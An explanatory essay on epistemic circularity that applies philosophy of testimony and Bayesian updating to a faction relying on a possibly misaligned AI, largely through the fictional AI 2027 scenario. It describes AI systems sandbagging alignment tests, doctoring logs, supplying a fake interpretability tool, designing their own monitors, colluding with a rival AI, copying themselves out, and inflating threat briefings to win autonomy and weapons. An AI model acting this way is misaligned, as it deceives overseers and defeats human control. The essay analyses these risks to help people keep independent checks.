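# Relying on a distrusted AI to judge both a rival's threat and the AI's own trustworthiness

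## One suspect source, two judgments

A state, army, company or political party in a conflict may judge how dangerous its opponent is by relying on an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reads intercepts, translates broadcasts, sorts satellite images and writes the summary its leaders see. If the leaders come to suspect that the system has aims of its own, they face danger from both the opponent and the AI, and protecting themselves against one usually leaves them more exposed to the other. Restricting the AI weakens them against the opponent, while giving it more power to keep up means they have more to lose if the suspicion is right. They therefore have to compare the two dangers, but most of their evidence about the opponent comes from the AI. So does much of their evidence about the AI itself, because it writes its own logs, explains its own decisions and may even help run the tests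 its developers use to catch misbehaviour.

The side that has to decide is the *faction*, and its human opponent is the *rival*. The faction's *threat estimate* is the probability it assigns to the rival posing a grave danger. Its *trust estimate* is the probability it assigns to the AI being honest and on its side. A *misaligned AI* pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A *suspect source* is a human or AI whose honesty or aims are in real doubt when someone uses its reports. The faction has a suspect source, but does not know that it has a misaligned AI.

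A misaligned AI could gain from a high threat estimate even if none of its aims concern the rival. A faction that believes an attack is close will connect the AI to more of its systems, let it act with fewer approvals, and put off audits. Switching the AI off for a month to inspect it, which is disruptive even in quiet times, will begin to seem too dangerous with the rival about to attack. The faction will loosen its control even if it still distrusts the AI as much as before, because the rival now looks like the larger danger. The AI doesn't have to make any claim about itself for this to happen, so a faction that scrutinises only what the AI reports about its own conduct would miss it.

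That argument rests only on incentives. No one has yet documented a misaligned AI that deliberately skewed a government's view of an enemy, and the adviser that reports on a rival in the *AI 2027* scenario is fictional. A misaligned AI also wouldn't always benefit from raising alarm. Some aims would be easier to achieve under a faction that feels safe, and a frightened faction might negotiate with the rival, perhaps over limits on AI itself. An honest AI would also raise the alarm if the rival really were dangerous, so an alarming report does not by itself show misalignment. How much the report should change estimates of the rival's threat or the AI's trustworthiness depends on how often an honest AI and a misaligned one would each send it.

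### Asking the man whether he is honest

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that when a man's honesty is in question, it is ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out that he would claim to be honest either way. Reid used the example to criticize attempts to prove by reasoning that reasoning is trustworthy, which he thought had the same problem.

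The philosopher William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, illustrated the general pattern with eyesight. You believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I confirm it by looking. Many successes like this one seem to give us good inductive evidence that eyesight is reliable, but every one of them rests on somebody's eyesight. Alston called it epistemic circularity when we support the reliability of a source with beliefs that themselves rest on that source. This differs from the circularity of "p, therefore p" because the conclusion is not among the premises, but we have to rely on eyesight in practice before we can accept any of those premises. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, adds a condition that matters a good deal for the faction, which is that a track record is circular only if nothing except the source itself has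 checked the entries. One *independent check*, meaning evidence that the suspect source did not produce, select or interpret, is enough to begin breaking the circle.

Two versions of the mistake need separating, since a faction could easily avoid one and commit the other.

Jonathan Vogel's fuel gauge example from 2000 illustrates *bootstrapping*. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works, and she has no other way to find out how much fuel is in the tank. On day one the gauge reads full, so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge is right. She does the same the next day, when it reads a quarter. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings and decides that the gauge is reliable. Her procedure is flawed because a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record.

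Roxanne sounds foolish, but an organisation can do the same thing even if nobody in it is foolish. In January the AI reports that the rival has moved a brigade to the border, and a clerk enters the movement in the database. In June a reviewer checks the AI's accuracy by comparing its reports with the database, finds that they agree, and writes that the system has performed well.

*Self-verification*, which is more direct, means accepting a source's own statement that it is reliable. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) illustrates it with Raymond, a visitor to an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves incorrectly, and fools at random. Raymond meets an islander and has no evidence about which kind he is. He asks whether the islander is a knight, is told yes, and believes it.

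A yes to Raymond's question can carry some information, because a fool might have said no. Barnett considers a case in which the source is equally likely to be a knight, who is always right, a fool, who is right half the time, or a knave, who is never right. The knight says yes, and so does the knave, because the true answer is no. The fool says yes half the time. After a yes, the probability of a fool drops from one third to one fifth, while the probabilities of a knight and of a knave both rise to two fifths. The visitor is still exactly as unsure as before whether the next answer will be true.

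A faction that asks its AI whether the AI is loyal is in much the same position. The answer might expose a merely erratic system, but the faction can't use it to tell a loyal system from one with a reason to hide its aims, because both would give the same answer. The faction is slightly worse off than the comparison suggests. A knave is wrong about everything, so one question with a known answer would expose him, but a misaligned AI could answer nearly everything correctly and deceive only when deception serves its aims.

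### Is there anything special about self-reports?

Most people find it natural to be stricter about an AI's claims about itself than about its claims about other things. Barnett's paper is about whether this difference has any basis, and he presents the dispute as an argument over Roxanne.

On the view he calls reductionist, the difference does not matter. You may believe a source only if you already have good reason to think it reliable. Roxanne had no such reason, so she should not have believed on day one that the tank was full, or anything she inferred from that. Raymond had no such reason either, so he should not have believed the islander about the weather or about being a knight. The circularity of both procedures is then just a conspicuous case of a general error, believing a source whose reliability is still in question.

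Antireductionists say that there is a further fault peculiar to circular reasoning. The usual motive is that they want to be more generous about ordinary reports. They would let Roxanne believe that the tank is full, at least in some versions of the story, and stop her only when she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Barnett replies that it is very hard to stop her there. The following steps lead from the belief they allow to the one they forbid:

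1. Roxanne is justified in believing on day one that the tank is full.
2. If she is, then she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct on day one.
3. If she is justified in believing that, then she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days.
4. If she is justified in believing that it made no errors, then she is justified in believing that it is reliable.
5. So she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

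An antireductionist who accepts the first line and rejects the last has to find the broken link.

Perhaps the faulty step is the move from "the tank is full" to "the gauge was correct". There is good precedent for blocking such inferences. If a wall looks red to me, I cannot use that to rule out that it is a white wall under red light, because it would look the same. But this precedent gives the antireductionist less than she needs. I plausibly needed some other ground for dismissing the trick lighting before I could believe that the wall was red. It does not follow that I may believe the wall is red while keeping an open mind about whether it is white. If her inference is blocked, Roxanne has to do something like that. She would believe that the tank is full, see the needle at full, and understand that together these mean the gauge was right, yet withhold judgment on whether it was. One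 can avoid this by holding, as some philosophers do, that in some situations no attitude is justified, not even suspending judgment. Barnett considers that a serious drawback.

Small risks of error add up, so a reader may reasonably believe each statement in a long book and still doubt that the whole book is free of mistakes. But ten readings are too few for this to justify Roxanne in trusting each one while doubting the full record. If she trusts each reading as she would a gauge that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, she should be about 99 per cent confident that all ten were right.

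The remaining option is to say that she may believe in the flawless record but may not infer reliability from it. This is harder to defend. A gauge that picked at random among five possible readings would get ten in a row right about once in ten million attempts, so anyone who believes the ten readings were correct cannot reasonably dismiss them as evidence of reliability.

So Barnett gives up the first line. Roxanne was never entitled to believe the gauge about the fuel.

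A cautious analyst might feel untouched by this, since cautious analysts do not *believe* the AI's reports; they give them some weight. Barnett has a case for them too. Alice knows that the islander in front of her is either a knight or a knave, with even odds, and she has no idea whether it will rain. He says it will. She does not go so far as to believe him, but she leans a little towards rain. Having done that, she must also lean a little towards his being a knight, since only a knight would be right about the rain, and she has bootstrapped after all, by inches. What she should have done was to give his answer the weight that his *expected reliability* allows. This is the average of his possible success rates, each weighted by its probability:

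ER = Σ Pr(success rate = n%) × n%

For Alice, the chance that his answer is true is ½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50%, so if she started out thinking rain was as likely as not, his answer should not change her confidence. If he were either a knight or a fool, the chance would be ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%, and she could justifiably be 75 per cent confident of rain, provided that he had no tendency to favour one answer over the other. If she trusted his answer more than that, she would be implicitly assuming that he is more reliable than her evidence supports.

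If Barnett is right, the faction needs a justification for relying on the AI's reports about the rival before it reads them, and that same justification would entitle it to believe the AI's reports about itself. A faction doubts the AI selectively if it dismisses the AI's assurances of loyalty because any AI would give them, but then plans around the AI's account of the rival's intentions.

The two kinds of report are still not exactly equally credible. If a source is equally likely to be a knight or a fool, its claim to be a knight deserves a confidence of two thirds, while its claim that another islander is a knight deserves three quarters. The gap arises because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, whereas he can be wrong about others in either direction. The size and even the direction of the gap depend, as Barnett notes, on which kinds of source there are and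 how common each kind is. He also sets aside sources that are biased only on some subjects, but a faction has to consider them. The threat estimate governs how much freedom the AI gets, so the rival is one of the subjects on which a misaligned AI would have most reason to mislead. This undermines any hope the faction might have that the AI deceives only about itself, which would be reasonable if the AI had nothing to gain from its answers about the rival.

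Antireductionism does not help the faction either. It allows trust in a source that one merely knows nothing about, as Roxanne knows nothing about her gauge. But a positive reason to think a source unreliable undermines every belief that rests on it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and those beliefs cannot then restore confidence in the source. Someone who doubts her colour vision, for example, cannot confirm that it works by relying on the colours she sees. If the faction really suspects the AI, both views therefore lead to about the same conclusion.

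### The reply that everyone reasons in circles

Someone in the faction may object that this standard is impossible to meet, because everybody trusts something without proof, and that the AI shouldn't have to pass a test that human eyes would fail.

The objection has serious philosophical support. Alston argued that a track-record argument for the senses can justify its conclusion despite being circular. If a perceptual belief is justified whenever it rests on experience in the normal way and there is no overriding reason against it, then the premises about goldfinches can be justified, and can support the conclusion, without anyone first establishing that the senses are reliable. Requiring proof of reliability in advance starts a regress, because whatever supplies the proof will need its own proof. James Van Cleve has argued that we may have to accept some circular reasoning because the alternative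 is to know nothing. Matthias Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, agrees that no one can defend the reliability of memory without using memory, and he extends the point to witnesses. He considers it dogmatic to believe a witness reliable solely because the witness says so, but he thinks someone who has a rich body of the witness's testimony and examines it critically can use it to judge the witness.

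However, Alston's defence does not cover the faction, because it holds only in the absence of overriding reasons, and the faction has reasons for suspecting its AI. Alston also conceded that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who doubts its conclusion in practice as well as in theory, because that person will doubt the premises too. In a later book he said more bluntly that such arguments do little to sort good sources from bad ones. If crystal balls were reliable, a crystal-ball gazer could give the same kind of proof, which he called "a stone instead of bread".

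Steup's proposal is more useful, and a faction would be foolish not to compare its AI's reports with one another. This is likely to catch inconsistent errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related point about eyesight, starting from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If vision were randomly unreliable, we would notice the many contradictions it produced, but if it were systematically unreliable, we might go on trusting it. An AI that exaggerated the rival's strength by a steady margin, or always chose the more hostile of two plausible readings, would produce reports with few contradictions. Those reports might be more consistent than honest ones about a confused situation.

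The larger difference between eyes and AI systems is that people have no substitute for their senses. Alston called a source *basic* if any otherwise sound argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. Even a photograph of the goldfinch doesn't help, because somebody has to look at it. An AI adviser is not basic in this sense. The faction had diplomats, informers and aerial photographs before it had the AI, and it can check the AI's reports against them. Bondy points out that most track records outside philosophy are non-circular in this way, and that a real Roxanne would notice the fuel gauge's needle falling as she drove and rising when she filled the tank.

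How much this helps depends on how much of the checking is still done without the AI. A photograph that the AI picked out of ten thousand is not an independent check on its report, and neither is a defector's interview that it translated. As the faction hands over more of the collecting and sorting, its AI moves closer to being a basic source for that faction, though this was not inevitable. The remaining checks also work better for some claims than for others. Photographs can confirm a count of tanks, but a threat estimate rests largely on what the rival intends to do with them, and an AI that was accurate about the tanks could still mislead the faction about the rival's intentions.

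## The AI 2027 scenario: an adviser that reports on the rival

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario and the fullest published account of a faction relying on an AI it distrusts to judge both its rival and the AI itself. It describes, month by month, how an American company called OpenBrain loses control of its AI systems during a race with a Chinese company called DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a forecast and wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, discarding drafts until they had one they found plausible. They admit that much of it is guesswork. In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the dates as close to the team's single most likely timeline, with their median estimates somewhat later, and say they hope none of it happens.

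Because AI 2027 is a story, it specifies who knew what at each stage and who had told them. A reader can therefore look for the points at which the faction could still have checked what it was told, though a story can't show that a real AI would behave this way. The faction here is the American government together with OpenBrain, and the rival is China. The plot splits into two endings at a committee vote in October 2027. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using an AI it has reason to suspect, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

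### The vote to keep using Agent-4

By September 2027, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. AI 2027 tells the reader that Agent-4 is misaligned, but OpenBrain's staff have only a collection of odd results. Agent-3, the previous model, finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended) when random noise is added to them. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been holding back on purpose. Probes that read its internal activity often detect thoughts about deception and takeover, but the probes also give false alarms, and some of Agent-4's work requires it to think about those subjects. Further experiments don't settle whether Agent-4 is scheming, but they establish that OpenBrain's methods could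 not reliably detect scheming or train it out, so clean test results are only weak evidence that Agent-4 can be trusted.

The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. DeepCent is also only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead and with it control over the future. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, a new committee of company and government representatives hears both sides. The chief executive suggests a compromise of extra safety training and better monitoring at almost full speed, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

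Humans, not Agent-4, made the argument about DeepCent, and it is true within the story, because AI 2027 gives the same two-month gap when it describes the race from Beijing's side. The threat estimate is about right at this stage, and Agent-4 has not influenced it, so a faction with perfect intelligence about its rival might have voted the same way. Agent-4 has influenced the trust estimate, by recognising the short, simple alignment tests as tests and behaving well in them. The committee still has independent checks, because Agent-4 does not control the researchers, the probes or Agent-3. The rivalry did its damage by raising the amount of proof that the worried researchers had to produce. It had also strengthened Agent-4's position beforehand, because OpenBrain put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity partly for fear of Chinese infiltration.

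There was a reasonable case for the vote to continue. In the other ending, where the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies saved a week apart. Every copy claims that its research is too complicated for humans to follow, a lie they can all tell without coordinating. But when the researchers ask about the details, the copies contradict one another, which is enough to get Agent-4 shut down. Its replacement speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and the United States loses its lead over China, as the executives had feared. The safety team was also right that a closer investigation would settle the matter, but the committee could only have learned that by slowing down to investigate.

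### Agent-5 chooses what the committee sees

In the race ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, so the humans eliminate some of their own best evidence. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November, Agent-5 has learned from the company's emails and internal messages and understands what would make the committee order a halt. It ensures that no such evidence appears and arranges a steady supply of reassuring evidence instead.

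One of Agent-5's products is a fake interpretability tool, which is supposed to show what an AI model is thinking. The tool gives the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Unlike Roxanne with her fuel gauge, OpenBrain can check the tool against cases it already understands, and the tool passes. This track record isn't circular, but it covers only questions that humans can already answer, which don't include whether Agent-5 is loyal.

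OpenBrain still uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is colluding with it, and the other two are too weak to follow what it does. Agent-2, the weakest, ends up doing most of the monitoring, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5 and nobody can justify paying more for a less capable system. OpenBrain could in principle build a smarter version of Agent-3, but only Agent-4 and Agent-5 understand the techniques well enough to do it. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. Humans can still read all of the code, because Agent-5 considers it too risky to show them a fake version, but they can't understand it. OpenBrain therefore has several monitors and full access to the code, but no independent check on Agent-5.

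By this point the AI firmly controls the estimate of its own trustworthiness, while the estimate of the rival's threat still rests largely on fact. OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent has grown from two months to three. Although a larger lead would presumably make a pause less risky, OpenBrain's leaders respond to China's request for one by asking the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The argument against pausing in October was that the lead was too small to risk, but by November it is that the lead is too valuable to give up. The faction could have noticed this change without examining any AI if it had written down in advance how large a lead would justify a pause.

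The best outside evidence about the AI comes from Beijing. Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary with their case that the AI is misaligned, and he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. The Americans treat the offer as a sign of weakness.

AI 2027 includes a mirror image of this in its other ending, where the United States has a trustworthy AI by 2028 and China does not. American diplomats tell the Chinese, correctly, that their model DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China hands over a copy. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that China could run in its own data centres. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2, which has been running security across those data centres, might have sabotaged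 the tests, but the discussion makes no progress.

A rival may be the only outsider with both the skill and the motive to examine a faction's AI, but it also has a motive to lie about what it finds. The more dangerous the rival seems, the less the faction will trust its warnings. A misaligned AI that raises its estimate of the threat therefore discredits one of the few sources that could expose it, and the alarm also leads the faction to loosen its controls on the AI.

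### The briefing on Chinese weapons

By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising Cabinet members, members of Congress and military leaders, most of whom talk to it for hours a day. Officials with classified material use separate copies on secure machines. But Agent-5 has built in ways for those copies to pass important secrets to the rest, so an official who used the secure copy to check the ordinary one would be consulting the same source twice. A few people notice that Agent-5's advice seems to play down arguments for anything that would go against its interests, but nobody listens to them because the evidence is circumstantial. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control.

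The AI begins to mislead people about the rival only after that. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that weapons able to resist all of this can be ready within a few months. The generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment throughout the military. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs are making the same argument about the United States.

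Agent-5 first gains the government's trust, then uses that trust to frighten the generals into giving it factories and weapons, which it had lacked until then. A faction that waited for a suspicious report about the rival before questioning its AI would already have missed its last plausible chance of keeping control.

AI 2027 also never says that Agent-5 made the weapons up. Both governments set up special economic zones in which AI acts as central planner, and by 2029 both countries are full of new weapons. Even if the claims in the briefing were false at the time, they became true because each side believed them. Agent-5 deceives the generals more by leaving out that it and DeepCent-2 have already agreed to support each other against the humans. The generals are therefore wrong about who will control the weapons, even if they are right that the weapons exist.

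In 2029 the two AIs reverse course and propose peace. Under the treaty, both countries are to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly act for the good of both nations. Agent-5 is now lowering the estimate of China's threat while raising the estimate of its own trustworthiness. International monitors watch the United States replace the chips that run Agent-5, and China goes through a similar procedure. The monitors can confirm that the new system is running everywhere, but they cannot discover that it will serve the two misaligned AIs that designed it. Agent-5 exaggerates the rivalry and later helps to end it, both in pursuit of the same aim, so a faction that guarded only against alarming advice would have welcomed the treaty.

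*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) involves a cruder deception. An AI called U3 uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, which weakens human resistance before U3 releases biological weapons. Agent-5, by contrast, gets what it needs from preparations for a war that never happens.

The two deceptions also differ in how easily they could be refuted and how long they must be believed. A photograph or a call to the other capital might refute a forged report that an enemy has attacked or is about to, but the forgery has to be believed only until the fighting starts. A warning about what the rival could build by next year is much harder to refute, but Agent-5 needs it to remain credible through many months of armament, while people on both sides look at the results.

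### How persuasive would Agent-5 have to be?

AI 2027 depicts Agent-5 using ordinary lobbying and office politics. It leaves open whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything, and says the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many important people in the scenario already believe that Agent-5 deserves their trust, and they also have elections, jobs and China to worry about.

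The vote on Agent-4 supports them, since humans got that far with hardly any help from an AI. The weapons briefing does too, because an American general in an arms race doesn't need much persuading that China is building weapons. Experiments will have to determine how much present language models can change people's minds, but these scenes would be plausible even if the effect were modest.

Agent-5 differs from a lobbyist in how much of the evidence it controls. A lobbyist can argue that a product is safe, but he can't usually write the safety tests, decide which results the regulator sees, and supply an instrument that passes every calibration and gives false readings only about him. Agent-5 does all of this, and the committee never notices a slip. A sceptic should therefore question the technical claims, because the plot depends more on them than on gullible officials.

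Agent-4 expects the noise experiment and deliberately underperforms on some unrelated tasks as well, so that its weakness in alignment research won't stand out. It gets caught because it guesses wrong about which tasks the researchers will use for comparison. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that a real system at this level would not get caught, but it also expresses uncertainty about how much effort a real company would put into catching it. The story could end in September if the safety team were better staffed.

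### What spies and satellites would find

A government has other ways of learning about its enemy, and these might correct a false briefing. In the scenario, human spying works fairly well for a while. China has several spies inside OpenBrain's restricted project, often coerced, for instance because they have families in China. China learns about Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4 before the Americans catch the last of the spies in August 2027. American agencies are watching China too, and are confident that they would get advance notice of any very large operation to steal OpenBrain's models.

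AI 2027 comes closest to an answer about 2028 in a footnote listing what Agent-5 might offer the military. Agent-5 could take over military intelligence, where close to a million people now process the data the United States collects on its enemies. It could give each piece of data more attention, draw better conclusions, and work faster and more cheaply. It could also hack, recruit sources and conduct interrogations. If the generals accept, satellites would still take photographs, but Agent-5 would decide which ones matter and what they show. By responding to the threat this way, the faction would lose the independent checks it needed to assess that threat.

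Suppose the generals turned that part down and kept their own human intelligence service. Its satellites would show real Chinese factories going up quickly, and a well-placed spy in Beijing would accurately report that Chinese leaders feared the United States and were arming as fast as they could. Both would confirm the briefing, because by then the AIs' advice would have made it true. Good sources could correct a lie about weapons that did not exist, but they would help much less if the AIs' advice had led both sides to build them.

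The one useful thing the spy could report is where the fear came from. If Washington learned that Beijing's AIs were making the same case and also asking for more autonomy, it would have grounds to doubt both sets of AIs. The argument might still be correct on each side, since arms races do frighten both parties. But officials would have a reason to ask what the threat looked like before the AIs began describing it. At that time, in November 2027, the Chinese leadership was openly asking for a pause.

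### Would a rival's AI give the game away?

In August 2027, the intelligence agencies' main concern about a rogue AI is that it might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary for protection. Agent-5 instead stays where it is and allies itself with the adversary's AI, a possibility the agencies had not considered.

AI 2027 explains that DeepCent-2 recognises Agent-5's behaviour as what it would do itself if it had the chance. The two want different things, but both would rather divide the future than fight over it. They build Consensus-1 to enforce this bargain, and it gradually replaces them both. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that neither side then has to trust the other, because a side that backs out when the replacement is 30 per cent complete has to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's.

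Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* accepts that the two AIs may have good reason to cooperate but doubts that they could manage it. DeepCent's model couldn't tell whether the much more capable Agent-5 was cheating in the design of their joint successor, so it would demand a larger share to cover the risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would concede. Merging two sets of values that are spread through two enormous networks might also take years, during which humans could grow suspicious or a third system could overtake both AIs.

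Gatlen suggests a lottery as a simpler bargain. Suppose that open conflict would destroy both AIs half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40 per cent of the time and DeepCent's model 10 per cent. They could instead agree to delete one of the two by lottery, with Agent-5 surviving 80 per cent of the time and its rival 20 per cent. Both would double their chances of surviving. But each would still need proof that the loser had been deleted, and there is no stronger party to enforce the result.

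AI 2027's 30 per cent argument addresses desertion halfway through. It doesn't answer the used car objection, because a treaty-enforcing AI protects the weaker side only if that side can tell what the AI will enforce. The only available reply is that AIs this advanced would know how to give a successor exactly the aims they chose. AI 2027 does say that such treaties would become possible once someone had solved that problem, and in the story Agent-4 solves it within about a month. Gatlen puts the chance of that at 7.4 per cent and labels the figure as intuition.

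If he is right, the plot loses the treaty, which needs collusion, but it keeps the weapons briefings. Even if the two AIs had never communicated and each wanted to destroy the other, each would get more weapons and fewer restrictions by telling its own generals that the other country was about to strike. That shared incentive alone could produce the same alarming advice in both capitals. So even if an investigator ruled out contact between the AIs, both briefings could still be dishonest.

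Rival AIs might expose each other, and the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores how. This later scenario, from the group that published *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. When the warnings about Agent-4 leak, the President orders it and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other, a far more ambitious version of something developers already do. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and it is right. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own logs, and it points investigators to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's logs. The human scientists can't tell which AI to believe. Officials conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, but the President has it shut down anyway.

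That is a better outcome than the 6–4 vote, even though the evidence is still ambiguous. It helps a great deal that the United States now has another model nearly as good. AI 2027 makes this point when Agent-4 reflects that only the United States and China have a workable alternative, and so have less to lose by giving it up. A second AI may be more useful to a faction as a replacement for the first than as a source of evidence about it.

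In Beijing, meanwhile, the leading Chinese model has secretly joined forces with a stolen copy of Agent-4, and it covers for Agent-4 by nudging Chinese experts to doubt the American findings. A story spreads that Washington rejected Agent-4 because it refused to serve American dominance, which appeals to leaders who already believed that the United States wanted to dominate the world. The leaders still freeze their copies of Agent-4, since their own model is now almost as capable. Across the scenario, whether an AI exposes or protects Agent-4 depends on that AI's own aims and depends little on which country it works for, so a government that doesn't know its AI's aims can't tell which it will do.

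Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen other countries. It repeats the story that Washington rejected it for refusing to serve American dominance, and it claims to care about the interests of all nations. It concedes that the leaders have good reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the United States even less, because the Americans are building a superintelligence that will make every other country a client state. It tells them they can host it and shut it down if it misbehaves, or be left behind. More than a dozen governments start using it, cautiously at first. The leaders can accept the offer without believing Agent-4's assurances about itself, as long as they think the United States is the greater danger, and Agent-4 has also told them how great that danger is.

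## A worked example: what an alarming report should do to belief

A leader who receives a warning from a suspect source has two estimates to revise: how dangerous the rival is, and how far the source deserves trust. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives a way to revise them together. Take the probability of each possibility before the report, multiply it by the probability of receiving that report if the possibility were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a grave threat T and an alarm A, the rule is:

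P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) / P(A)

P(T | A) is the probability of the threat given the alarm. An alarm is strong evidence of a threat only if the alarm would have been much less likely without a threat, and that depends on what kind of source raised it.

The numbers in this example are made up. Before any report, the faction's threat estimate is 0.20 and its trust estimate is 0.70, and it treats the two questions as independent. An honest AI gives the right answer about the rival 90 per cent of the time. A misaligned AI always reports a grave threat, because a frightened faction will give it more freedom. The faction asks about the rival, and the AI reports a grave threat.

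| Possibility | Probability before the report | Chance of an alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave threat, honest AI | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| Grave threat, misaligned AI | 0.06 | 1 | 0.060 |
| No grave threat, honest AI | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| No grave threat, misaligned AI | 0.24 | 1 | 0.240 |

The products add up to 0.482. The two rows with a grave threat contribute 0.186 of that, so the threat estimate should rise to 0.186 / 0.482, or 0.39. The two rows with an honest AI contribute 0.182, so the trust estimate should fall to 0.38.

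The faction should therefore be almost twice as worried about the rival as before, and its trust in the AI should fall to a little over half its earlier level. It can take the report seriously and still count it against the AI. The faction began by thinking a grave threat unlikely, so it expected an honest AI to raise the alarm only 26 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one to raise it every time.

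### The same alarm, counted in a circle

A faction that takes the report at face value ignores the two rows with a misaligned AI. Its threat estimate becomes 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69.

Suppose it then enters the report in the AI's record as correct. An honest AI gives a correct report with probability 0.9. A misaligned AI that always raises the alarm is correct only when the threat is real, which has probability 0.2. The new trust estimate is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or 0.91. This repeats the fuel gauge mistake with a single report. The alarm should have cut trust to 0.38, but it raised trust because it was counted as correct before anyone had looked at the rival.

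To see how this affects the decision, suppose that a dangerous rival and a misaligned AI would harm the faction equally. Suppose also that using the AI removes the rival's threat and that restricting it removes the danger from the AI. The faction's risk is then the threat estimate if it restricts the AI, and the probability that the AI is misaligned if it uses the AI.

| | Risk if it restricts the AI | Risk if it uses the AI |
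|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After the alarm, calculated correctly | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| After the alarm, calculated in a circle | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Restricting the AI was the safer choice before the alarm and still is afterwards. The alarm should hardly affect the decision, because the danger from the AI goes from 1.5 to 1.6 times the danger from the rival. The circular calculation reverses the choice. A faction that used it would restrict the AI only if it thought losing control of the AI was about eight times as bad as losing to the rival.

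This conclusion depends on the assumption that the losses are equal. If defeat by the rival would be twice as bad as anything the AI might do, the faction should use the AI even on the correct figures.

Further alarms make the two methods diverge. Suppose the AI repeats its warning the next week, and an honest AI's mistakes are independent from week to week. The correct threat estimate rises only from 0.39 to 0.41, while trust in the AI falls to 0.28, because a run of alarms is what a misaligned AI would produce. The faction that takes each alarm at face value now puts the threat at 0.95.

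A suspicious faction can make the opposite error by counting the alarm twice. After the alarm lowers its trust in the AI to 0.38, it may use that lower trust to discount the same alarm, which gives a threat estimate of 0.27 instead of 0.39. In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) call this mistake pre-screening, in which people use an expert's statements to judge his credibility and then use that judgment to interpret the same statements. They show that pre-screening makes first impressions last, and that people who hear the same experts in a different order can end up disagreeing. The correct calculation starts from a trust of 0.70 and uses the alarm once to revise both the trust and threat estimates.

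Even officials who avoid both errors may disagree. Suppose one official starts with a trust estimate of 0.90 and a colleague with 0.30, and both put the threat at 0.20. After the alarm, the first should put the threat at 0.54 and the chance of a misaligned AI at 0.30, so he should want to use the AI. The second should put the threat at 0.25 and the chance of a misaligned AI at 0.90, and should want to restrict it. Rereading the AI's report won't settle their disagreement. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (2021) explores how people with different initial trust in a source give the same evidence different weight, so that their beliefs diverge without any bias about the question itself.

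Either kind of AI would say "I am trustworthy", so the statement leaves the probability at 0.70 × 1 / (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 1) = 0.70. If a scrupulous AI sometimes declined to vouch for itself and a misaligned one always vouched for itself, the statement would count slightly against the AI.

### Adding an independent source

Now suppose the faction also has an informer in the rival's capital who is right 80 per cent of the time and has no connection with the AI. If he confirms the threat, the threat estimate rises from 0.39 to 0.72 and trust in the AI recovers from 0.38 to 0.54. If he denies it, the threat estimate falls to 0.14 and trust to 0.26.

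The informer's answer determines what the faction should do. If he confirms the report, the rival is the larger danger, at 0.72 against 0.46 for the AI, so the faction should use the AI even though the odds that it is honest are close to even. If he denies the report, the AI is the larger danger, at 0.74 against 0.14 for the rival. The informer is less accurate than an honest AI would be, but he is more useful here because his mistakes don't depend on the AI's aims.

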